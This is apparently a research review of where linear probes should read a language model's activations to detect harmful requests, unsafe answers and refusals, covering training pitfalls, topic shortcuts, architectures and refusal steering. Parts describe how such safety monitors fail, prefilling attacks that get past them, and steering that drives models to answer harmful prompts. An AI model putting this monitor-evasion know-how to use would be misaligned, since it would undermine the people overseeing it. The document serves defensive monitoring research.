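These figures describe whole vectors on mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the removed content relates to harm. The near-zero effect that Weng and colleagues measured for MLP outputs suggests that MLPs rarely remove harm signals on a large scale, at least just before the answer begins. The positive values in later layers are consistent with late updates partly repeating what the stream already contains.

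### What a probe on every layer can weight

He and colleagues' probe reads all layers at once, which changes the argument. Take a linear probe that reads the state after each of the $L$ blocks, with a weight vector $w_\ell$ for each state. An update from block $k$ is present in the state after block $k$ and in all later ones, so the probe's score is

$$s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell^\top x_\ell + b = v_1^\top x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} v_k^\top (a_k + m_k) + b, \qquad v_k = \sum_{\ell=k}^{L} w_\ell$$

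The vector $v_k$ is the effective weight on block $k$'s contribution. These vectors can take any values, because the probe's weights can be set to $w_k = v_k - v_{k+1}$ for every block but the last, and $w_L = v_L$. For example, the probe reads block 20 alone if its weights are $v$ on the state after block 20, $-v$ on the state after block 19, and zero on all other states. Only the embedding $x_0$ can't be weighted independently, since it shares the first block's weights unless the probe reads it separately.

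So the accumulated output of earlier layers can't by itself make such a probe fail. This may be one reason reading many layers helps. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with all layers, and probes on fewer layers let more attacks through. A simpler reason would be that several imperfect readings are better than one.

In the formula, a linear probe on post-block states also has to apply the same weights $v_k$ to the attention output $a_k$ and the MLP output $m_k$. It therefore can't ignore attention completely, the way a probe on MLP outputs can.

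Adding the state between the two modules, $x_k^{\text{mid}} = x_{k-1} + a_k$, removes this limit:

$$a_k = x_k^{\text{mid}} - x_{k-1}, \qquad m_k = x_k - x_k^{\text{mid}}$$

*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) uses the same identity to recover a module's output from two neighbouring states. A linear probe on all the mid-block and post-block states, plus the embedding, can therefore reproduce any linear probe on attention outputs, MLP outputs or both, and with unlimited data and perfect training it could never do worse than those probes.

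How much the mixing lowers the AUROC depends on the other module's output. In the earlier example, the MLP output alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the attention output in the same block varies independently in the same entry with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC of the sum is 0.84. A quiet direction, where the attention output varies little, would again avoid the loss, and the probe now has to avoid interference from only one other vector instead of dozens.

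Mixing doesn't easily explain why the stream would do worse than both of its parts. Along a single direction, if the two outputs vary independently and their signals point the same way, the sum is at least as readable as the worse of the two. In chemistry, the stream scored below both attention and MLP outputs on Llama and Gemma. Mixing could still cause this if each module is noisy where the other carries the signal, or if their signals partly cancel. The stream may have trailed attention outputs by as little as 2.2 points on Llama and 1.1 on Gemma, so this is only weak evidence that something else is involved.

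The probe in He et al. has 262,000 weights, but that count doesn't show whether it read one vector per layer or two. If it read the residual stream both halfway through and at the end of each block, mixing can't explain the gap, which must come from training or limited data.

Rounding is a minor exception to this algebra. Many models store activations in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding an update of 0.5 to an entry of 300 therefore leaves it at 300, and subtraction cannot recover the update. Most entries are far smaller than that, so this should rarely matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes keeping the whole stream in 32-bit precision, which avoided the problem.

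### What training has to find

A linear probe that can represent a subtraction won't necessarily learn it. In the example with a noisy earlier state and an MLP output that separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, the best probe gives the later state a weight of 1 and the earlier state a weight of −1. If both weights start at zero, plain gradient descent at first changes only the weight on the later state, because the earlier state has the same average in both classes. It takes further steps to give the earlier state the negative weight that cancels the noise.

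| Weight on the later state | Weight on the earlier state | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.92 |

A probe on the MLP output starts at 0.92 because it has nothing to cancel. If training ends too soon, the residual stream probe scores lower, even though it could have matched the MLP probe.

He and colleagues trained for up to 10 epochs (passes through the data) in biology and 20 in chemistry, stopping early if validation performance no longer improved. Early stopping shouldn't interrupt steady progress, but it can end training during a plateau, and the epoch limit applies in both cases.

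Their training settings limit how far the probe's weights can move. One of their other training sets, for high-stakes conversations, has 9,908 examples, which makes about 1,550 steps with batches of 128 and 20 epochs. At their learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, AdamW can't move a weight much further than 0.08 from its starting point in that many steps. A probe can still produce large scores if many entries push in the same direction, but it may not be able to learn a precise subtraction that depends on a few small entries.

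Shah and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high and trained for 100 epochs, and their two sites differed by only 0.01 in held-out accuracy. That is consistent with longer training narrowing the gap, but it is hardly evidence, because the data, layers and probes were so different.

### Unequal scales and enormous values

A probe that reads the residual stream at all layers gets short vectors from early layers and long ones from late layers, so with AdamW the late layers change its score most in each training step. If harm is easiest to detect in the middle layers, a briefly trained probe will rely too much on the late ones. The updates that layers add to the stream also grow with depth, but in Llama 3.1 70B they grew more slowly than the stream, so a probe on updates probably has this problem to a lesser degree.

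A few entries of the stream are larger still. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the sums after each layer and found up to four entries per hidden state that were far larger than the rest. It defines these massive activations as entries above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest reached 7,000, while the median was about 0.3.

At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, one step on the weight of that single entry can change a token's score by

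$$7{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{-5} = 0.35$$

Even if the other 4,095 entries all had the median size and pushed in the same direction, together they would change it by only 0.06. He et al. did not use Mixtral, but the example shows how one entry can make training unstable at a learning rate that is slow for all the others.

Massive activations in the residual stream carry little information about the prompt. They sit in the same few positions of the vector and stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). In tests on Qwen3 4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the state of an affected token points in almost the same direction whatever the input. A fully trained probe can ignore such an entry or offset it with its constant term, but a probe on the residual stream has to do so in most layers.

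MLP outputs can contain the enormous values too. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced them to the output of one "spike" MLP. A probe on MLP outputs therefore reads them in that layer, but a probe on the residual stream also reads them in many later layers. Only a few tokens have them, which limits their effect on a probe at either site. For example, a probe that averages windows of 16 tokens divides the effect of a single affected token by 16.

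A large component shared by all prompts causes a similar problem by slowing the probe's training. If every state has one entry of about 10 and harm shifts another entry up or down by 1, gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the large entry. Learning speed depends on the square of an entry's size, so the probe learns the useful weight up to 100 times more slowly than the weight on the large entry. AdamW partly corrects this by adjusting the step for each weight, but not when the shared component is spread over many entries.

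### Weight decay can help either site

Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, which is similar to adding a penalty on their squared length. It's tempting to assume that this hurts the stream, because subtraction needs extra weights. For a probe on all post-block states, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} \lVert w_k \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \lVert v_k - v_{k+1} \rVert^2, \qquad v_{L+1} = 0$$

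A probe on updates pays for $\sum_k \lVert v_k \rVert^2$ instead. Weight decay therefore pushes the stream probe towards weighting neighbouring blocks alike.

Weight decay favours a probe on the stream when the signal builds up steadily across blocks, and a probe on the updates when the signal is confined to a few blocks. If only one block in the middle carries the signal, the stream probe needs a weight vector on the state after that block and the opposite vector on the state before it, so its penalty is twice that of a probe on the block's update. If all 32 blocks write a useful signal in the same direction, the stream probe can read it from the final state alone and is penalised for only one weight vector, while the probe on updates is penalised for 32.

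Using a low-variance direction that contains only a weak trace of the signal incurs a large penalty at any site. If the trace is a tenth as strong, the probe's weights must be ten times as large, which makes the penalty 100 times as high.

Ordinary weight decay is unlikely to matter for He and colleagues' probes. At PyTorch's default strength of 0.01 and their learning rate, it would shrink a weight by less than 0.1% over 1,550 steps.

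### The flaw in cosine distance

Some comparisons use no probe and instead report the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the average activation on harmful prompts and the average on benign prompts. This distance doesn't show how well a probe would work.

Suppose all prompts share a component of length $c$, and harm adds +1 or −1 in a perpendicular direction. The two averages are $(c, 1)$ and $(c, -1)$, so

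$$1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{c^2 - 1}{c^2 + 1} = \frac{2}{c^2 + 1}$$

| Shared component | Cosine distance | AUROC, standard deviation 1 | AUROC, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

A linear probe does equally well in both rows because it gives the shared component a weight of zero, even though the cosine distance differs by a factor of 20. Cosine distance also ignores the spread within each class, which determines whether a probe works well or barely beats guessing.

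Adding an update to the stream tends to bring cosine similarities closer together, even when harm is not involved. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) found that adding a module's output back to the stream made the vectors at distant positions in a text more similar and reduced the contrast between near and distant positions, while normalisation did the opposite. Massive activations can have an extreme effect on cosines. For example, two otherwise unrelated vectors that share an entry of 7,000, with 4,095 other entries of around 0.3, have a cosine distance below 0.00001.

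In *Why residual streams are the wrong place to probe for safety*, Cappelli measured a cosine distance of 0.063 for the stream and 0.392 for the MLP output in layer 16 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. He mistakenly concluded that the signal collapses when the block adds the two. Two sites that are equally easy to separate would give these values if the shared component were 5.5 times as large as the harm offset in the stream and 2.0 times as large in the MLP output.

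LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post. Its script uses only eight harmful prompts, such as "How do I make a bomb?", and eight benign ones, such as "What is machine learning?". The script measures only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the post's figures for the MLP output. MLP outputs may well be the better site to probe in Phi-3, but finding out requires training probes and testing them on new prompts.

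### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Standardising the inputs is the easiest test. At each site and layer, a researcher subtracts each entry's mean over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. A linear probe can represent the same classifiers before and after this step, because its weights and constant can undo the change, so any improvement must come from the probe's training. The model's own normalisation isn't a substitute, because it rescales each token by a different number.

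The next step is to train every probe until its loss stops falling, tuning the learning rate and regularization penalty separately for each site on validation data. Repeating this with a quarter, half and all of the training examples would show whether probes on the residual stream do worse mainly because they have too little training data.

Testing for mixing within a block requires two more probes. The first reads the embedding and the combined update $a_k + m_k$ of every block. It can represent exactly the same classifiers as a probe on the embedding and all post-block states, but doesn't have to learn any subtractions. The second reads both the mid-block and post-block states.

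If MLP outputs beat the residual stream at the start, as in chemistry, the results would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| Standardising the inputs closes it | Unequal scales or a large shared component |
| Longer training closes it | A learning rate that was too low, or stopping too early |
| More examples steadily shrink it | Dilution that the probe lacked the data to get round |
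| Combined updates do as well as MLP outputs, but post-block states don't | Difficulty learning the subtractions |
| Combined updates and post-block states both lag, and adding mid-block states closes the gap | Mixing within a block |

Several causes may contribute, so researchers should test each change alone and then in combination. If a probe trained on post-block and mid-block states together still does worse than one trained on MLP outputs, the cause can't be missing information, except for what rounding loses. More data, a better penalty or longer training should then close the gap. All of this takes little computation, because researchers can save the activations once and train all the linear probes on the same files.

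## How the detection task changes the best site

"Harmful content detection" can mean four tasks: recognising a harmful request, recognising a harmful answer, predicting a refusal, or predicting an unsafe answer before the model writes it. Attention outputs are the best-supported choice for recognising short harmful requests, and MLP outputs are the natural first choice for predicting refusals. The evidence on recognising harmful answers is mixed, and the main study on predicting unsafe answers covers only the residual stream.

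### Four tasks under one name

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the tasks differ. A user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gives the prompt a score of 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe answers gives it 0.069. Both scores are right, because the request is harmful but the answer is safe. A model can also refuse a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

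| Task | What the label describes | Site to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The user's message | Attention outputs | They beat MLP outputs in all 36 models that Weng and colleagues tested |
| Harmful answer | The answer, or the whole exchange | Unclear | He and colleagues found MLP outputs best in chemistry and mostly attention outputs in biology |
| Coming refusal | Whether the model will decline | MLP outputs | MLPs write most of the refusal signal, but this is not a comparison of refusal probes |
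| Unsafe behaviour | Whether the coming answer will be unsafe | Unknown | Li and colleagues read only the residual stream after each block |

An unsafe answer usually requires both a harmful request and a failure to refuse, so it makes sense to try predicting unsafe answers with a probe that reads attention and MLP outputs together. Weng and colleagues' prompt reminders also worked best when signals from both modules guided the choice.

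### Two results that seem to conflict

Weng and colleagues found that attention outputs beat MLP outputs in all 36 models they tested, but He and colleagues found the opposite in chemistry, where MLP outputs led by up to 9.8 points. The choice of models can't explain the different results, because Weng and colleagues also tested all three models that He and colleagues used. However, the two studies differ in almost every other way.

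| | Weng and colleagues | He and colleagues, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test text | Short requests | Exchanges from red-teaming |
| Benign test text | Requests with similar wording | Exam questions, chemistry tasks and real chats |
| Label | The request | The exchange |
| Tokens read | The last one before the answer | All |
| Layers | A separate probe for each, with the AUROCs averaged | One probe for all |
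| Measure | AUROC | Log-space AUROC |

**Layers.** Combining layers can reverse a ranking even if the data stay the same. Suppose that at each of 32 layers, attention outputs separate harmful from benign prompts by one standard deviation and MLP outputs by only half of one. A probe on a single layer then has an AUROC of 0.76 for attention and 0.64 for MLP outputs. If the attention outputs all repeat the same signal, combining them adds nothing. If the MLP outputs vary independently, their combined separation is

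$$0.5 \times \sqrt{32} = 2.83$$

standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. MLP outputs would lose at every layer and still win easily in a combined probe. Real layers lie somewhere between these extremes, and neither study measured how much the layers at each site repeat one another.

The two studies also cover different parts of the ROC curve. Weng and colleagues tested on 30 harmless prompts, so one false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 3.3%. About three quarters of the range that log-space AUROC covers lies below that rate, so there could be a large gap between the sites at low false-positive rates that their results do not show.

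The difference in token position probably doesn't explain the conflict. In the reasoning models that Weng and colleagues tested, attention outputs had a clear lead within the reasoning but almost none at the boundaries between parts of the text. If ordinary conversation behaves like reasoning text, reading every token should help attention outputs, but the opposite happened in chemistry.

The labels differ less than they appear to. He et al. tested their probe on exchanges, but they describe their chemistry training data as single-turn queries. The probe may therefore have learned mainly what a harmful request looks like, so its results don't show that MLP outputs are better for detecting harmful answers.

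### What the biology results rule out

The biology tests by He and colleagues narrow the list further. They use the same three models, all-layer probe and measure as the chemistry tests, and He and colleagues report a single average length of about 3,000 tokens for both subjects. Yet attention outputs did best in biology on Llama and Gemma, and the change from chemistry on Llama is probably too large to be due to random seeds.

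So the probe's design, the length of the exchanges and the measure can't be the whole explanation, although they may matter in combination with something else. Besides the subject itself, the training examples and the benign test text differ, and the chemistry probes trained for up to 20 epochs instead of 10.

One possibility is that chemistry depends more on factual knowledge. Telling a request for a nerve-agent precursor from a request for a solvent requires knowing what the compounds are for. Many researchers think that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, so MLP outputs might show this difference best. In a request such as "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", the harm comes from combining familiar words, which attention does. This explanation would fit both results, but it is a guess, and it doesn't explain why biology, which also needs expert knowledge, did not favour MLP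 outputs on every model.

No experiment has isolated any of these differences. A good first step would be to train one probe on all layers, using the same prompts as Weng and colleagues. If MLP outputs then performed best, combining layers would be enough to explain the conflict. If attention outputs still performed best, the next step would be to run separate probes for each layer on the chemistry data.

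### Recognising harm and predicting behaviour

Li and colleagues tested whether probes that recognise harmful requests also predict unsafe answers. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and wrapped requests in text that resembled either a benchmark or a casual conversation. On average, the probes had an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting harmful requests but only 0.83 for predicting unsafe answers. A pool of three safety classifiers scored 0.90 and 0.84 on the same two tasks.

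The researchers acknowledge serious flaws in these first figures. The wrappers contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The researchers also picked the best of three probe types for each model after seeing the test results. This probably inflated the probes' scores, so the 0.83 figure is not evidence that the probes predict behaviour well.

They then ran a cleaner study with new probes. They fixed the item numbers, kept copies of the same request from appearing in both the training and test data, and trained logistic regressions to predict directly whether the answer was unsafe. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of four judge models labeled it unsafe. The probes read one fixed layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

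| Model | Unsafe answers out of 1,000 | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column is the important one. Half of the 1,000 requests are harmful. Imagine a probe that recognises every harmful request but has no idea which ones the model will answer. If all 49 of Llama's unsafe answers follow harmful requests, this probe ranks them above all 500 benign requests and ties with the 451 harmful requests that received safe answers. Since a tie counts as half, its AUROC for unsafe answers is

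$$\frac{500 + 0.5 \times 451}{951} = 0.76$$

A probe can therefore score 0.76 without any information about the model's behaviour. The same probe would score 0.5 on harmful requests alone. The new probes score 0.81 to 0.97 on these requests, so they predict which ones the model will answer.

There are few unsafe answers, and the 95% interval for Qwen3 over all requests runs from 0.807 to 0.947. The labels also come from other language models, which may share mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants to predict unsafe answers should train on labels for answers rather than requests. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

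The best site for recognising harmful requests may not be the best for predicting unsafe answers. If refusal depends on late MLP outputs, as Weng and colleagues' results suggest, the ranking of sites could easily change between the two tasks. Testing this would only require saving attention and MLP outputs alongside the residual stream and training the same probes on each.

### Probes that read the answer

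Some attacks are easier to detect once the answer has begun. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and the model continues from there. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed averaging the hidden states of the first five generated tokens, scoring the average with a linear probe, and stopping the answer if the score is high.

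The paper appeared in June 2026 with very good results, but in November Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave all the empirical results unsupported, including those for this probe.

The paper's theoretical argument does not depend on the experiments. It concerns defences that compare an activation $h$ with a region $R$ of typical benign activations, and step in only if

$$\mathrm{align}(h, R) < \tau$$

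An attack that keeps $h$ well aligned with $R$ gets past such a defence almost by definition. Whether real prefilling attacks do this is an empirical question. The same argument also applies to defences that check every generated token, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer reading the answer.

Li and colleagues compared reading positions in the flawed first part of their study. For the three models with repeated runs, moving from the best prompt position to the best answer position changed the AUROC for unsafe behaviour by between −0.003 and +0.009. This is surprisingly little, since the first words of an answer often reveal a refusal. However, the probes read at most eight generated tokens, and the test did not cover prefilling. A probe that keeps reading through a long answer could still gain much more.

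### Topic words instead of intent

A probe can also score well by learning something other than harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the last token's residual state in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each classifier learned to tell one harmful dataset from one benign dataset. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of prompts from two harmful datasets they had not seen.

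To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. They also flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contained alarming words. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

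Part of the collapse on new datasets may come from badly placed thresholds, since Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC. Better training data also helps. The probes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* were trained on data without a punctuation shortcut, and they performed well on unfamiliar harmful datasets. Li and colleagues tested request probes on prompts from an outside source and found AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.61 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Probes can therefore learn more than vocabulary, but we can't conclude that they have from a high score on familiar data alone.

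Shortcuts can also determine which site performs best. Suppose two sites each provide one number with a standard deviation of 1. The topic of chemical weapons and harmful intent both raise this number, but by different amounts.

| | Site that mostly shows topic | Site that mostly shows intent |
|---|---|---|
| Increase from the topic | 3 | 0.5 |
| Increase from harmful intent | 0.5 | 2 |
| AUROC against benign text on other topics | 0.99 | 0.96 |
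| AUROC against benign text on the same topic | 0.64 | 0.92 |

A researcher who used only everyday conversations as benign text would choose the site whose activations mostly encode topic. A probe at that site would flag chemists' harmless text as harmful.

The choice of benign text has a large effect in practice. He and colleagues tested their chemistry probe, which reads MLP outputs, on the same harmful exchanges against several kinds of benign text. These are the log-space AUROCs:

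| Benign text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions (MMLU) | 99.87% | 99.94% | 97.90% |
| Real chats about other topics | 87.63% | 86.84% | 89.14% |
| Real chats about chemistry | 68.00% | 69.92% | 76.82% |

The probe's performance drops by 12 to 20 points when the topic changes from other subjects to chemistry, so topic does affect it. But exam questions, which are full of technical terms, are the easiest of the three for it to classify, probably because of their format. Length could be another clue, because a long text has more windows that might score high. In another test by Li and colleagues, answer length alone predicted the label on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, while their probe scored 0.728.

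MLP outputs are the more likely site for topic detection, since an MLP can respond strongly to a single word such as "sarin". Detecting chemistry in general doesn't explain the chemistry results, though, because most of the benign text there is scientific, and a site that showed only that a text was about chemistry should have done badly. MLP outputs could still have done best by exposing the names of nerve agents, which harmless chemistry questions rarely include.

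He et al. tested biology probes on 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, that they wrote around 64 alarming terms. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the main test sets, as did a fine-tuned language-model classifier. The standard biology probes read attention outputs, so using that site does not prevent the drop in performance. Running the same test with the names of chemical weapons at all three sites would show whether probes on MLP outputs detect intent or vocabulary.

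### Tasks other than harm

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on the residual stream detected hallucinations, or made-up answers, better than a score based on attention, but the gap is little evidence about where to put a probe. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.997 on a question-answering benchmark in three models, and the attention score reached 0.866 to 0.941. The attention score measures how evenly the attention heads spread their weights over the text and does not use the attention outputs. "MLP" in the study's results refers to a type of classifier, not to MLP outputs, and this classifier differed from a linear probe by at most 0.01.

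Zhao and colleagues directly compared sites for detecting knowledge conflicts and found that the residual stream did best in later layers, unlike in the chemistry tests. A site that works well for one target can therefore be a starting point for another, but it may not be the best site there.

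## How the model's architecture changes the best site

A model's architecture determines which vectors a probe can read, but no experiment has yet shown that it determines which works best. Direct comparisons of harm probes cover a few transformers that differ in training as well as design. For models that replace attention, the main evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, conclude from such tests that a refusal direction has to come from a module's output instead of the residual stream. Their result is much weaker evidence about where to detect harm, because harm was also easy to read from the residual stream.

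| Design | What a block adds to the residual stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each module | The module's raw output | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 |
| Normalisation before and after each module | The module's normalised output | Gemma 2 |
| Parallel modules | Attention and MLP outputs, both computed from the same state | Pythia |
| Mixture of experts | A weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, in place of the MLP output | Mixtral 8x7B |
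| State-space model | The output of a recurrent scan, after a projection | Falcon-Mamba 7B |
| Hybrid | Scan outputs in most layers, attention outputs in some | Zamba2 7B |

### Normalisation before or after a module

In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each module $M$ normalises its input, and the block adds whatever comes out:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + M(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

The original transformer instead normalised after the addition, which *Peri-LN* (2025) writes as $\mathrm{Norm}(x + M(x))$. This rescales the whole stream each time, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of updates, and subtracting one state from the next doesn't recover what a module added.

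Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each module:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \mathrm{Norm}\big(M(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big)$$

In Gemma 2, "attention output" can mean either the raw output of the attention module or the normalised vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Code that saves the module's output often captures the raw vector. If the length of that vector differs between harmful and benign prompts, a probe can use the difference only before normalisation. He and colleagues refer in their main text to "attention and MLP outputs", which could mean either tensor.

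Normalising the output also limits how fast the stream grows. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the second normalisation starts training with a gain of $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. If each layer adds two independent updates of this size, all of them together raise the stream's mean squared entry by

$$2L \times \frac{1}{L} = 2$$

With a gain of 1, the increase would be $2L$, or 100 in a model with 50 layers.

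This growth has little effect on the model itself. *GeoNorm* (2026) points out that dividing the final state by any number leaves the normalised result unchanged. But a probe on the raw stream has to handle the different scales. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that hidden states have more regular sizes in models that also normalise module outputs. Stream probes are therefore probably easier to train on those models.

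The chemistry results of He and colleagues don't support this. The residual stream trailed MLP outputs by nearly as much on Gemma 2 as on Llama, and by more than on Qwen. Either scale is not the main cause of the gap, or other differences between the models hide the effect of scale.

### Attention and MLP in parallel

Some models, such as the Pythia research models, give both modules the same input:

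$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

In models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, the MLP can't use the information that attention brings in from other tokens in the same block. The first block's MLP output at the last token of a chat prompt is therefore identical for every prompt, because the chat format always ends with the same token. In later blocks, the MLP can use only what attention brought in during earlier blocks.

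It would be natural to expect a slightly larger lead for attention outputs in the early layers of such models, and little change later.

  

Neither He and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues tested a parallel model, so this remains an expectation. The state halfway through the block, $x + a$, doesn't occur in parallel models, although a researcher can compute it from saved activations.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

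A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few run. If $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$, the block adds

$$m = \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, E_e(x)$$

Mixtral 8x7B uses two of eight experts per token. Their combined output $m$ is the closest equivalent to an ordinary MLP output, and it exists at every token. A single expert's output is an awkward site to probe because it is missing at tokens the router sent to other experts.

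The router's choices are another possible signal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) counts how often each expert is the router's top choice on 200 harmful prompts and on 200 harmless ones, then compares the two counts, because raw counts mostly reflect ordinary language processing.

In Mixtral, the router's choice of experts was a weak signal of harmful content. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found only modest separation between the two kinds of prompt. Most experts were used for both, and the differences varied with depth. A probe on the experts' combined output would probably do better, since that vector also contains what the experts computed, but neither study tested one.

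### The selective scan, step by step

A state-space model has no attention. It processes the text from left to right and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. In Falcon-Mamba 7B, the model that Bosco and Srinivasan studied most closely, each layer has one module, called a mixer. It does the following at every token:

1. It computes three quantities from its input $x_t$: a step size $\Delta_t$, an input selection $B_t$ and a readout selection $C_t$.
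2. It fades the old memory and writes the new token into it. The share of the old memory that survives is $f_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$, where the matrix $A$ is fixed after training.

$$h_t = f_t\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,x_t\,B_t$$

3. It reads from the memory and adds a direct contribution from the current token, scaled by another fixed matrix, $D$.

$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

4. It projects the result to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds it.

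The step size controls how strongly a token overwrites the memory. Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 5, with $A = -1$, $B_t = 1$ and $x_t = 1$. A step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value and gives a new memory of 4.62. A step size of 2 keeps only 14% and gives 2.68, most of it from the new token.

Falcon-Mamba has no MLP, so the mixer output is the only update in each block. Bosco and Srinivasan trained linear harm probes on this output and on the three quantities inside the scan:

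| Site in Falcon-Mamba 7B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Step size, $\Delta$ | 0.95 |
| Input selection, $B$ | 0.79 |
| Readout selection, $C$ | 0.78 |
| Mixer output | 0.99 |

The test prompts came in harmful and benign versions with matching templates and lengths. A probe that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, so wording and length explain little of the result.

The gap between $\Delta$ and the two selections may be partly due to their difference in size. In this generation of Mamba models, $B$ and $C$ typically have 16 entries per token, while $\Delta$ has thousands, so a linear probe gets far more inputs at $\Delta$, regardless of what each quantity does in the model.

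A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model relies on a site. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced $\Delta$ with a constant, harm stayed just as readable at the mixer output, and the refusal rate barely changed (from 91.7% to 95.8% on 24 prompts). They conclude that $\Delta$ reveals harm but doesn't control refusal.

The mixer output also worked well in Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code model based on the newer Mamba-2 state-space architecture. Probes on this output exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 in 61 of 64 layers. They could detect harmful content even though the model rarely refuses anything.

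### Reading harm and controlling refusal

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a refusal direction must come from a module's output before the block adds it to the residual stream. Like Arditi and colleagues, they compute the direction as a difference of averages. They then add it to the activations to make the model refuse.

The residual stream complicates such tests because it is much larger than a single update. It is 7.8 times as large as the mixer output in Falcon-Mamba and 27.9 times as large as the attention output in Mistral 7B, so a push of a given size is much smaller relative to the residual stream than to either output. The matched-magnitude control uses the same absolute push in every condition and varies the source of the direction and the site where it is added. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, which was about 98% in both models without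 steering.

| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module output | Module output | 6% | 15% |
| Module output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Where they add the direction makes little difference. In Falcon-Mamba it can't make any, as they acknowledge, because adding a vector to the mixer output is the same as adding it to the stream right afterwards:

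$$x + (y + \alpha u) = (x + y) + \alpha u$$

The last two rows are the informative comparison because they differ only in the source of the direction. The 100% figure overstates how unsafe the output was, because the steered model produced garbled text that the automated judge counted as unsafe.

The result makes sense given how the stream builds up. Let $\delta(v)$ be the average of a vector $v$ on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. In Falcon-Mamba,

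$$\delta(x_\ell) = \delta(x_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \delta(y_k)$$

A direction estimated in the residual stream includes every difference that earlier layers wrote, even differences in topic and wording. Adding this direction pushes the model along all of them at once. A trained detector avoids this problem because it can give the unhelpful differences little weight.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results support the distinction between detecting harm and controlling refusal. They detected harm from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 1.00, but the weights of a good detector did not control refusal when used for steering. Their comparison of sites in Falcon-Mamba leaves out the residual stream, and its scores of 0.99 and 1.00 are too close to perfect to rank two sites.

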